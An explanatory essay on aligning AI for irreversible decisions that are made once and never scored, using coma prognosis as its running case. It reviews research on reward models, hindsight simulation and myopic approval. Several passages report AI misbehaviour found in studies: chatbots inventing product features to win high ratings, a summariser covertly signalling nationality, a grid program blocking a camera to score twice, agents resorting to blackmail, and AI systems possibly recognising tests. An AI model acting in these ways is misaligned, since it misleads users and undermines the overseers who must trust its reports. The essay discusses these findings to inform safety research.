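# Aligning AI for irreversible decisions that are made once and never scored

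## What it means for a decision to be made once and never scored

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by trial and correction. The system produces an output, a scorer such as a person, a test or the result of a game rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. This method tolerates many bad outputs because each one does little harm and later rounds of training correct the system.

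Some decisions cannot be made again to correct a mistake. Examples include a doctor and a family deciding whether to stop treating a patient in a coma, and a government deciding whether to release an organism that will spread by itself. In the coma case, nobody even finds out whether the decision was a mistake. Researchers are already building AI systems to predict recovery from coma, so the problem is practical.

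### Four properties

A *one-shot* decision is made once, with no later round that could correct a mistake or average it out. An *irreversible* decision can't be undone, or would take more to undo than anyone would accept. A case is *novel* when it falls outside what the training data or past records cover. A decision is *unscored* when the learner never receives outcome feedback, meaning information that arrives after a decision and shows how good its result was. The learner may be a model in training, a doctor or a regulator.

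It is easy to run these together, because the most alarming decisions have several of them at once. Ordinary examples pull them apart.

| Decision | One-shot | Irreversible | Novel | Unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | No, there is always another game | Yes, within the game | Rarely | No, the game has a result |
| Deleting the only backup | Yes, for those files | Yes | No | No, the owner finds out if a disk fails |
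| Approving a vaccine | No, the regulator can review it | Partly: approval can end, but nobody can take back a dose | Partly | No, trials and health records show the effects |
| Ending life support | Yes, for the patient | Yes | No, hospitals do it often | Yes |
| Releasing a self-spreading organism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: people may see its effects, but never the world without it |

Irreversibility alone does little to hinder learning. A chess program can't take back a move, but it still learns very well because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and another game follows.

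Whether a decision counts as one-shot also depends on whose decision it is. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit points out in a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006) that most people rarely marry, but marriages happen all the time across a population, so an institution can treat as routine what a person cannot. Similarly, ending life support happens once to each patient but many times a year in a large hospital. The hospital still mostly cannot learn from its series of patients as the chess program learns from its series of games, because its decisions are never scored.

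Other decisions never recur for anyone. The economist G. L. S. Shackle called a decision "crucial" when it changes the circumstances in which somebody makes it, so that nobody will face similar ones again. He contrasted such decisions with "divisible, seriable experiments", which people can repeat and to which probabilities apply comfortably. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* gives the example of a state choosing a new weapons system, whose enemies respond with weapons of their own, so that the strategic situation behind the choice no longer exists. Releasing a self-spreading organism is crucial in Shackle's sense, but ending one patient's life support is not, because the next patient arrives in much the same circumstances.

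### Why a score may never come

Sometimes the result exists and nobody looks at it. Suppose an emergency doctor sends a patient home without the definitive test for a disease. The patient either had the disease or did not, but the hospital's records will not show which. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as arising when the availability of an outcome depends on a prior decision. The labelled cases are then not a random sample of all cases. This kind of gap could in principle be repaired by paying for more tests.

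It is harder to learn what would have happened under the option nobody chose. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them; *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both as its standard examples. A bank could still lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse and watch what happens, but a hospital has no comparable option when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe a fictional patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests indicate severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. He would have died after the withdrawal even if the tests were wrong and he would have recovered with treatment, so the prediction looks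 correct in the hospital's records either way.

A death after treatment is withdrawn is worse than a missing outcome, because a learner that takes it at face value will always count the poor prognosis as correct. Good prognoses don't have this problem, since doctors continue treatment and a bad outcome shows them their mistake. Mertens and colleagues add that new tests can inherit the errors of old ones. If researchers check a new test against recorded deaths, and an older test prompted the withdrawals behind those deaths, the new test will look accurate when it repeats the older one's false alarms. The obvious remedy is to keep treating patients with a poor prognosis and see what happens, but this would impose on some of them the outcome that everyone wanted to avoid.

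*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at a single centre. For 1,431 of them, about 60 percent, the score is missing because the outcome under continued full treatment was uncertain. These patients died after doctors withdrew life support, or of organ failure or a further arrest where doctors may have limited treatment. For each case, the researchers asked several members of a panel of 38 specialists to estimate the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive had treatment continued. In 913 cases, at least one specialist put that chance at 1 percent or more.

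The threshold for that figure is low, since it counts a patient if even one specialist estimated at least a 1 percent chance of recovery. At a threshold of 10 percent, the number falls to 203, and all the specialists who reviewed the case agreed in only 18 of those. The typical estimate was below 1 percent. The study therefore shows that informed people disagree about a large number of these patients, not that most of them would have recovered. No later observation will settle who was right.

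In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models to predict patients' recovery, using ten defensible ways of filling in missing outcomes. The models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6 percent of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method gave no chance of recovery while another gave more than 10 percent. A developer who compared the models only on known outcomes would see no reason to prefer any of them, and might not notice that the choice mattered.

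The most common shortcut, which is to record every withdrawn patient as someone who would have had a bad outcome, has a specific fault. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, point out that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment, and learns much less about who could have recovered. (All three of these studies rely on specialist judgements from the same panel, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to.)

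*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings*, a study of patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest, provides some evidence on the other side. At one hospital, doctors and families continued treatment for some patients despite poor findings, and the study reports that long-term follow-up of these patients found no unexpected late recovery. This partly scores that hospital's procedure, which in most cases included at least seven days of observation, and the result is reassuring. It is weaker evidence about hospitals that decide sooner, and the patients whose treatment continued may have differed from those whose treatment stopped.

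The result of a decision may also become known too late for the person or system that made it to learn from it. An engineer who chooses a site for nuclear waste is predicting what will happen there over thousands of years. Even a ten-year delay is too long for training if the developer has retired the model by then and needed the correction for decisions in between.

Finally, the person who could judge the result may have died or been changed by the decision. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He now approves of a result he would have disapproved of when he made the choice. Even if we knew everything about his life, we would have no agreed way to score the decision, because it changed the person judging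 it.

### Missing facts and missing values

The boring father knew what would happen to him but had no settled view of how much it was worth. A decision-maker can lack either the information or the settled view, and the remedies are different.

A missing fact is something unknown about the world, such as how likely this patient is to wake or whether the organism will cross a mountain range. More observations of similar cases help, if there are any. A missing value is how good or bad an outcome would be for the person who has to live with it, and recovery statistics from other patients would not supply that, however many patients they covered.

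Philosophers disagree about how large the second gap is. Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) describes the view of L. A. Paul, who asks us to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you consult is delighted with the change, which is excellent statistical evidence that you would be pleased too. Paul argues that you still cannot know what that life would be worth to you, partly because becoming a vampire would change the values you judge it by. Her critics reply that this standard is too high. They argue that people who have never had a child can still learn a good deal about broken sleep from watching parents, and that partial knowledge may be enough for a reasonable choice. The critics seem right that we rarely know nothing about what an outcome would be worth to us. But partial knowledge is not enough when the decision depends on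 the part we don't know, as it sometimes does.

### Reward models and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new output. Last, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Developers use a reward model because people could not rate every output that training requires.

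A reward model gives each output a number, and the gap between two numbers corresponds to the chance that a person prefers one output to the other. Under the formula most developers use, a gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". Raters judge an answer as they read it, usually before it has had any consequences, so a rating is not outcome feedback in the sense defined above.

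Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner has done when it must act while still learning. It is the gap between what the learner achieved and what a chosen standard, often the best possible policy, would have achieved. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a mentor as the standard, a person or system that the learner can ask what to do.

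Some definitions of regret can hide a disaster because they compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. A learner that has already ruined everything has zero regret from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues object that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error, whereas a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

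### A running case

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers, which are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

An unconscious patient cannot say what they want. If the doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, which we value at 0. If they continue, the patient has a 0.2 probability of recovering to a life they would accept, worth +100. Otherwise the patient survives in a state worth *w*. We assume *w* is −40, meaning the patient would consider this state worse than death.

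The value of continuing is each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−40) = 20 − 32 = −12

Since −12 is below 0, withdrawing comes out ahead. To find where the choice flips, set the value of continuing equal to that of withdrawing:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × *w* = 0, which gives *w* = −25

Continuing is better if the patient would rate the impaired state above −25, and withdrawing is better if the rating would be lower. At *w* = −10, for instance, continuing is worth +12. The two calculations assume the same facts about the patient's brain and differ only in how the patient would feel about surviving in the impaired state.

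If treatment continues, this patient gets +100 or −40, never the expected value of −12. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, raises this objection to expected values in general, because they describe an average over endlessly many similar events, while people mostly care about the one that actually happens. The objection is fair if anyone reads −12 as a forecast. Standard decision theory instead uses it to weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something bad, and a one-time choice still requires that weighing. The calculation does assume that the list of outcomes is complete and that the numbers mean something.

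The probability of 0.2 is a fact about patients like this one, and *w* is a value. If treatment is withdrawn, nobody will check either one. If this patient would have recovered, the regret compared with the choice of someone who knew that is 100, but nobody will ever be able to calculate it. Continuing treatment shows whether this patient recovers, though a single recovery would be consistent with a probability of 0.2 or 0.02. Continuing may still leave *w* unknown, because a patient who survives in the impaired state may be unable to say what it is like.

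Anyone building or judging an AI system for this decision does best to start with values, because the answer reverses when *w* crosses −25, and medical data can't settle which side *w* is on. Expert beliefs come next, to supply the 0.2 and some idea of how far to trust it. Values and beliefs together make it possible to evaluate the options, including any that nobody has tried. The last step is to choose between acting now, waiting (a trial period of treatment may be worth its drawbacks), having the system ask somebody, and withholding the decision from the AI.

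## What training on human feedback can supply, and where it stops

RLHF is attractive for unscored decisions because it learns from ratings, and a doctor can rate a recommendation about life support even if nobody ever finds out how it would have turned out. It is much harder to tell whether a reward model trained on such ratings gives meaningful scores for the irreversible decision itself.

### The feedback loop, step by step

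Each step of the loop depends on something that ordinary training usually supplies without special effort.

| Step | What it needs | What an unscored, one-shot decision lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers collect training cases | Cases similar to those the system will face | Similar cases, if the decision is also novel |
| The model writes several answers to each case | Answers that do no harm while they are only text | Nothing |
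| Raters choose the better answer | Raters who can tell which is better | Experience of how such answers turn out |
| A reward model learns to predict the choices | Rating errors that cancel out | A way to detect errors that most raters share |
| Training raises the model's scores | A separate check that higher scores mean better answers | An outcome to check against |
| Developers find mistakes in use and retrain | Mistakes that come to light and do limited harm | Both of these |

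Raters can judge a recommendation before anyone follows it, even when it describes an action that nobody would dare to try. This advantage makes it possible to start training on human feedback for irreversible decisions.

Hiring more raters reduces random errors in the ratings but not errors that most raters share. If doctors disagree because some are tired or hurried, averaging more ratings brings the reward model closer to their typical opinion. But if nearly all of them underestimate recovery because they trained in hospitals that stopped treatment early, more ratings make the reward model reproduce that mistake more exactly.

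Training then makes the problem worse, because it searches for answers that score well, and some score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes a remedy for tasks that nobody can check objectively, such as diplomacy or moral philosophy. Developers train against the reward model until its scores no longer match an expert's judgement, update the reward model using the expert's written comments, and repeat. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the comments, were much less robust.

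Training on an expert's feedback keeps a system close to what the expert would say. For the coma patient, that may be the best standard available, but it substitutes the expert's judgement for the truth, and nobody knows how often the expert is right.

### Why many small decisions are forgiving

Feedback training works well elsewhere partly because the system can make mistakes for a while without doing serious harm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an idealised version of this the *low-stakes* setting, where nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

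In this setting, new kinds of cases are no longer a special worry. If the system handles a new kind of case badly at first, the developers retrain it on those cases and it adapts. Each bad decision does little harm, so the mistakes made before it adapts do little harm in total.

Christiano expresses the goal as a bound on the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want. The bound is of order

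ρ × *k* × √*T*

where *T* is the number of decisions and ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost. The delay *k* is the number of decisions that go by before the developers have retrained the system on the latest data. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which the figures below set to 1.

| Decisions (*T*) | Largest loss per decision (ρ) | Delay (*k*) | Bound | Largest possible total loss |
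|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 10,000 decisions and prompt feedback, the system loses at most 1 percent of what it could have lost. The bound on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. For a single decision, the bound equals the whole stake and so guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for the series of 10,000 if feedback arrives 100 decisions late, because it then allows the system to lose everything.

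The argument behind the formula adds up, decision by decision, the gap between what the system did and what the well-behaved system would have done. Standard results in learning theory keep such a sum to about √*T* for a learner that updates after each example, even if the examples keep changing. Those results require a convex problem, meaning roughly that the error has a single valley and the learner can always improve by moving downhill. Training a neural network is not convex, so Christiano offers the bound as something reasonable to expect and does not prove it. (Learners that may ask a mentor for help can obtain guarantees even where mistakes are irreversible, but they need the mentor.)

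The formula also separates two cases that are easy to confuse. For the release of a self-spreading organism, the bound is uninformative because *T* = 1. For a hospital that ends life support many times a year, *T* is large, but this does not help because the missing outcomes never arrive, which makes the delay *k* longer than the series.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers can calculate how much better one output is than another. Christiano concedes that they often can't, because the answer may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as the well-behaved one in expectation. For an unscored decision, someone has to estimate that expectation by judgement, so the bound is only as reliable as their judgement.

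### Rating before and after the outcome

A rater who judges an answer immediately has to predict its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *foresight* feedback and warns that the answer influences the prediction. A chatbot can earn a high rating from a customer by making them too optimistic. *Hindsight* feedback comes from a rater who has seen what happened afterwards.

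Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones for training is unethical. The study's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome instead. A second model, the simulator, predicts what will happen after the user acts on the advice. The simulator does not get its information about the world from the conversation, so a misleading answer cannot make the product look better in the simulation.

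The researchers tested this on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the table of features, so the user had to ask about them. Some entries were blank, which gave the chatbot an opportunity to invent something.

The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. Each of the three tasks had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, plus 1,200 separate test cases.

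The researchers had the table, so they could measure how good the advice really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and this true utility fell. The table gives the final results in the shopping task for Llama-2-7B, which was trained against a reward model using a standard method. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

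| When the rater judged | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After a simulated outcome | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot in the first row were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K, although its resolution was blank in the product table. After training on simulated outcomes, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television that did have 8K.

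The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second with RLHS. Right after the conversation, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's average rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with the first and +0.43 with the second. Buyers could also return the product, and measured by returns, 64 percent regretted their choice with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second.

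The user study matters because it tested real people, while the rest of the evidence comes from one language model judging another. The people were also misled and could not tell at the time. They read answers prepared in advance and shopped for imaginary products to meet requirements they had been given, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use, though its direction is hard to dispute.

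### When the simulator faces an unfamiliar case

RLHS removes the reward for influencing the rater's forecast. Whether the simulator's own forecast is right is a separate matter.

True utility was still positive when a weaker 7B model simulated the outcomes, but that doesn't settle the question for the coma patient. Simulating a purchase mostly meant checking a table to see whether the product had the required feature, and a weaker simulator misreads the table more often. There is no such table for the coma patient. A simulator trained on records that count every patient whose treatment was withdrawn as a bad outcome will show raters bad outcomes, and the raters will learn to prefer withdrawal from evidence that past withdrawals produced.

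Liang and colleagues prove a bound on one kind of simulation error, the loss from stopping the simulation too early. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the step before it, and the simulation covers *N* steps. The error in comparing two courses of action is then at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (range of possible rewards per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is 9 when the rater sees none of the future and about 0.05 after 50 steps. If the distant future matters more, so that γ = 0.99, the limit is still about 60 after 50 steps, out of a possible 100. The result supports using long simulations for decisions with long-term consequences, but it assumes that the simulated steps are correct.

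Another weakness appeared even in the shopping task. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes described the $950 machine as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome showed that the customer got adjustable racks, but not that they had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues explain that the rater in this version of the method sees the result only for the chosen product. They also tested a version in which the rater sees full information about every product, which requires someone to have that information. Doctors reviewing a withdrawal of treatment likewise see only what happened after the option that was chosen.

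The way raters give their answers can also lose information, which the running case shows. Suppose that raters compare withdrawing with continuing and see one simulated outcome of each. Withdrawing always gives 0. Continuing gives recovery in 20 simulations out of 100 and survival in the impaired state in the other 80. A rater who simply picks the better outcome prefers continuing 20 times and withdrawing 80 times. Under the usual formula, the reward model then scores continuing lower by

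ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

and the system recommends withdrawal. This would be the right answer at *w* = −40, where continuing is worth −12. But the raters would make exactly the same choices at *w* = −10, where continuing is worth +12, because −10 is also worse than 0. Counting which outcome is better discards how much better it is, and in this case the decision depends on how much.

If raters' choices vary more when two outcomes are close in value, as the theory behind RLHS assumes, their feedback would preserve some of the lost information. A more direct fix is to show raters the full range of simulated outcomes with their frequencies and ask them to judge the range as a whole. Someone still has to put the 0.2 and a description of the impaired state into the simulation.

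Showing raters simulated outcomes helps a good deal when the facts exist and the danger is that a system will persuade people to overlook them. In a novel case, a simulated outcome is another prediction. It may be better than the rater's own, but it calls for care because seeing it acted out makes it feel like an observation.

### Means mistaken for ends

Raters can also teach a system the wrong goal, even if they predict consequences perfectly, because they may choose something for what it leads to rather than for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which reason she has may cook vegetables for her forever when she would have been delighted with a healthy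 ice cream.

They show how much this can matter with a three-state example. A system starts in an ordinary state, which gives a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 for every step spent there, but leads directly to the goal, which gives a large reward *M*. After the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state. The best policy is always to move on, which gives an average reward of ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

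With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 100, moving on earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose people sensibly approve of reaching the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, and the reward model scores that state 5 instead of −1. Under the reward model, the system earns 5 per step by staying there and only about 1.03 by moving on, because moving on means a long wait before the next success. A system trained on these scores stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

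Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, if the learned reward includes any fixed share of a state's value as a means, however small, then for large enough *M* and small enough ε the policy with the highest learned reward is the worst one. They also prove that a common way of training reward models can produce this mixture. The training formula assumes that people judge only the rewards within the behaviour they are shown. If people also count what they expect to follow, then with unlimited data from comparisons between single steps, the learned reward consists entirely of each state's value as a means. More ratings would not help, because the formula's assumption is wrong for all of them.

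A situation is vulnerable when the system can rarely return to states that are good in themselves but can often return to states that are useful but poor. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so a cure happens only once, but the AI can keep earning approval for one-minute exercises indefinitely. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a game-playing system with a learned reward climbed a ladder toward a key, then stayed on the top rung.

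Human feedback on irreversible decisions often rewards a means to a good outcome. In intensive care, for example, a rater may approve of stable blood pressure because it makes recovery more likely. A system that learned to value stable blood pressure for its own sake could earn approval every hour by keeping the patient in the unit, whereas it could send the patient home only once.

The theorem's proof of severe misalignment covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. The theorem also concerns average reward over an endless series of steps, and a system that gives one recommendation and stops has no chance to linger. The danger is in the many small choices around the main decision, such as ordering another test or extending a trial of treatment. A builder should ask which of those choices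 the reward model scores as good in themselves.

### Approval in place of outcomes

If outcomes never arrive, a developer might train the system on a judgement of each step instead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. A human or other overseer rates each action by how useful it looks for the future. Training then optimises each action for its own rating and deliberately gives no credit for what follows. Any long-term planning in the system's behaviour has to come from the overseer.

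MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that the designer would not want. In one experiment, a language model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject each applicant based on the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. A model with ordinary training, unlike one trained with MONA, learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances as healthier for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

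In another experiment, a simple program moved boxes towards a hole on a grid. It was supposed to deliver one box but could score twice by blocking the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the released data that the program cheated in 91.5 percent of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

MONA looks well suited to unscored decisions, because the overseer approves actions without seeing their outcomes. But it does not prevent a single bad action that the overseer approves of, such as flattering advice. Farquhar and colleagues add that very large single steps are hard to evaluate, and recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Withdrawing life support, however, cannot be divided into smaller reversible steps. The overseer's foresight also limits the system, because an unfamiliar option that is better than anything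 they would think of may not win approval. This is a drawback in novel cases, although the same limit also blocks unfamiliar options that are disastrous.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue the opposite, that approval should not depend on consequences, even simulated ones. They tested a version in which it did. A fixed model made a loan decision from each summary, and the result became the summary's approval score. The summariser again learned to signal nationality, this time to the fixed model. They describe a range of methods between pure prediction by the overseer and ordinary reinforcement learning, and expect safety to decline as approval depends more on results.

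The two methods address different faults, so the dispute is easier to settle for a particular system. A model that writes one recommendation for one decision has little opportunity for multi-step scheming but can easily slant its answer to please the reader, so hindsight is the more relevant correction if a trustworthy simulator exists. A model that gathers the evidence, orders the tests, writes the summary for the family and then makes a recommendation can shape each step to make the next one look good. Training it on results, real or simulated, can reward it for doing so, which is the problem MONA addresses. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for then-current systems, except where even a low rate of disguised failure is intolerable.

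People cannot approve every step at scale, so the overseer's judgement has to come from another source. Heath replaced the perfect overseer of the grid experiment with a learned one, built from models that predict whether a move belongs to intended or cheating behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. That version was trained for only a few hundred to a few thousand steps, where the original used about a million, so the program may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. Heath could train the overseer only because labelled examples of cheating were available.

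### Reward models in unfamiliar cases

All of these methods eventually rely on a learned judge in cases that nobody has scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a system for work that people cannot reliably assess. Developers can break the work into parts that people can assess, or train on easier tasks and trust that the skill carries over.

Splitting the coma decision into parts helps, because specialists can check whether a system has read a brain scan correctly. But they can't check its judgement of what life in the impaired state is worth, or its final weighing, in the same way, so they still have to place some trust in its training to generalise. Some researchers expect that training on a widening range of checkable tasks will carry over to work that nobody can check, and point out that models already write well. *Automated alignment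 is harder than you think* argues in response that writing is easy to supervise, because people recognise good writing when they read it.

The direct evidence on reward models is mixed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that current reward models generalise poorly to new styles of answer, new questions and new subjects. In one experiment it covers, a reward model agreed with the correct preference 72.3 percent of the time on familiar prompts and answers, and 70.29 percent of the time when the prompts were translated into other languages. That drop is small, but translation is a mild form of novelty because the question stays the same. The result on familiar cases is more troubling, since the reward model was wrong in more than a quarter of them and guessing would be right half the time.

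*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tested a reward model for mathematics on 250 problems whose answers automatic checkers handle badly, and found that the reward model could carry over to them, though neither it nor the checkers were sufficient alone. These problems are hard to check because of their difficulty or the form of their answers, but they do have correct answers, which allowed the researchers to tell that the reward model was working.

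*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most, then has a trusted judge decide which is right. The test revealed systematic failures, and the researchers argue that fixed test sets cover too little to assess such models. An unscored decision has no trusted judge, but finding disagreement doesn't require one. A builder can train several reward models on the same ratings and check whether they disagree on the case at hand. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because they share the raters' mistakes.

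### Values learned from many scored cases

The most hopeful argument for training is that a system may learn values from many ordinary cases and apply them correctly in an extraordinary one, as people with good judgement do. There is now fairly strong evidence that something like this can happen.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's AI model Claude in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can protect its goals by unethical means such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. Training on about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included careful reasons for the good behaviour, and to about 1 percent with 85 million tokens.

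A very different dataset of 3 million tokens did as well. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no goal to protect and no action to take. The model trained on it also behaved better in a broader set of automated tests than models trained on scenarios close to the original ones. Those models had partly learned to pass the original test, while the effects of training on reasons carried over to situations that looked quite different.

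This result is encouraging for how an AI will handle new situations, but it is weaker evidence about unscored decisions. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail an engineer, so the researchers could count the failures. The running case has no agreed answer, so failures can't be counted in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

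Good behaviour in scored cases is also compatible with more than one value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Developers could not have told from the cheese conversations alone which value they were teaching.

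Something similar could easily happen in medicine. Suppose every scored training case involves a patient who wanted to live and a recommendation to treat. A system could learn either to prolong life or to do what the patient would want, and it would score equally well. The difference would first affect the recommendation for a patient who would rate the impaired state below −25, and that recommendation would not be scored.

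The same study offers a partial remedy in teaching the reasons explicitly before training on examples. In tests of unethical behaviour by AI agents, this combination lowered the rate from 68 to 5 percent for one model and from 54 to 7 percent for another. Adding either explanations or more detail to a set of rules improved results, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. A developer can therefore do a good deal to make a system learn a value, but must already know which value is right.

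*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict how training a model on one value will change its behaviour on others. The researchers trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 of the 66 values they drew from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They then measured how each model's behaviour shifted on all 66, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted the shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering). The best methods, which compare the model's internal activity when it applies each value, reached 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so for any method of this type.

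The spread of values is partly predictable, and the internal patterns were similar across models, which suggests better prediction is possible. For now, a developer who trains a system to be compassionate cannot tell from the word "compassionate" what it will do when compassion conflicts with honesty towards a family. The developer has to test the system on cases where somebody can recognise a good answer.

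### Practice before a first attempt

People sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. He says people manage this by working first in lower-stakes settings that are "sufficiently analogous" to the real one, until they can be confident about it. He adds that a critical decision need not be worrying. If a new bottle of water were poisoned, you could not learn from the mistake of drinking it, but bottled water is almost never poisoned.

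Not every one-shot decision is hopeless, because a system that has first practiced on thousands of relevant scored cases may have an excellent chance of getting it right. The low-stakes bound is uninformative for a single decision only because it does not account for this practice. The system's chance of success depends on how similar the practice cases were to the decision it faces.

The moon landing suggests how practice has to resemble the real attempt. Practice has to exercise the parts that could fail and show whether they work. Engineers could do both by firing an engine on the ground to learn how it would burn in flight. Where practice and the real attempt differ, people need to understand the difference well enough to allow for it, as they did with lower gravity. The thing being tested must also behave in practice as it will in the real attempt. An engine does, but an AI system might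 not if it can recognise a test. Carlsmith singles out the possibility that AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn about their motives in safer settings.

For the coma patient, the probability of recovery comes closest to meeting these conditions. A model can practice on patients whose treatment continued, because its predictions can be scored against what happened to them. But doctors mostly continued treatment for patients who looked more likely to recover, so the practice cases may include few patients like this one (statisticians call this a lack of overlap). Releasing an organism into the wild meets the conditions less well, because a trial in a cage doesn't reproduce the conditions of a mountain range.

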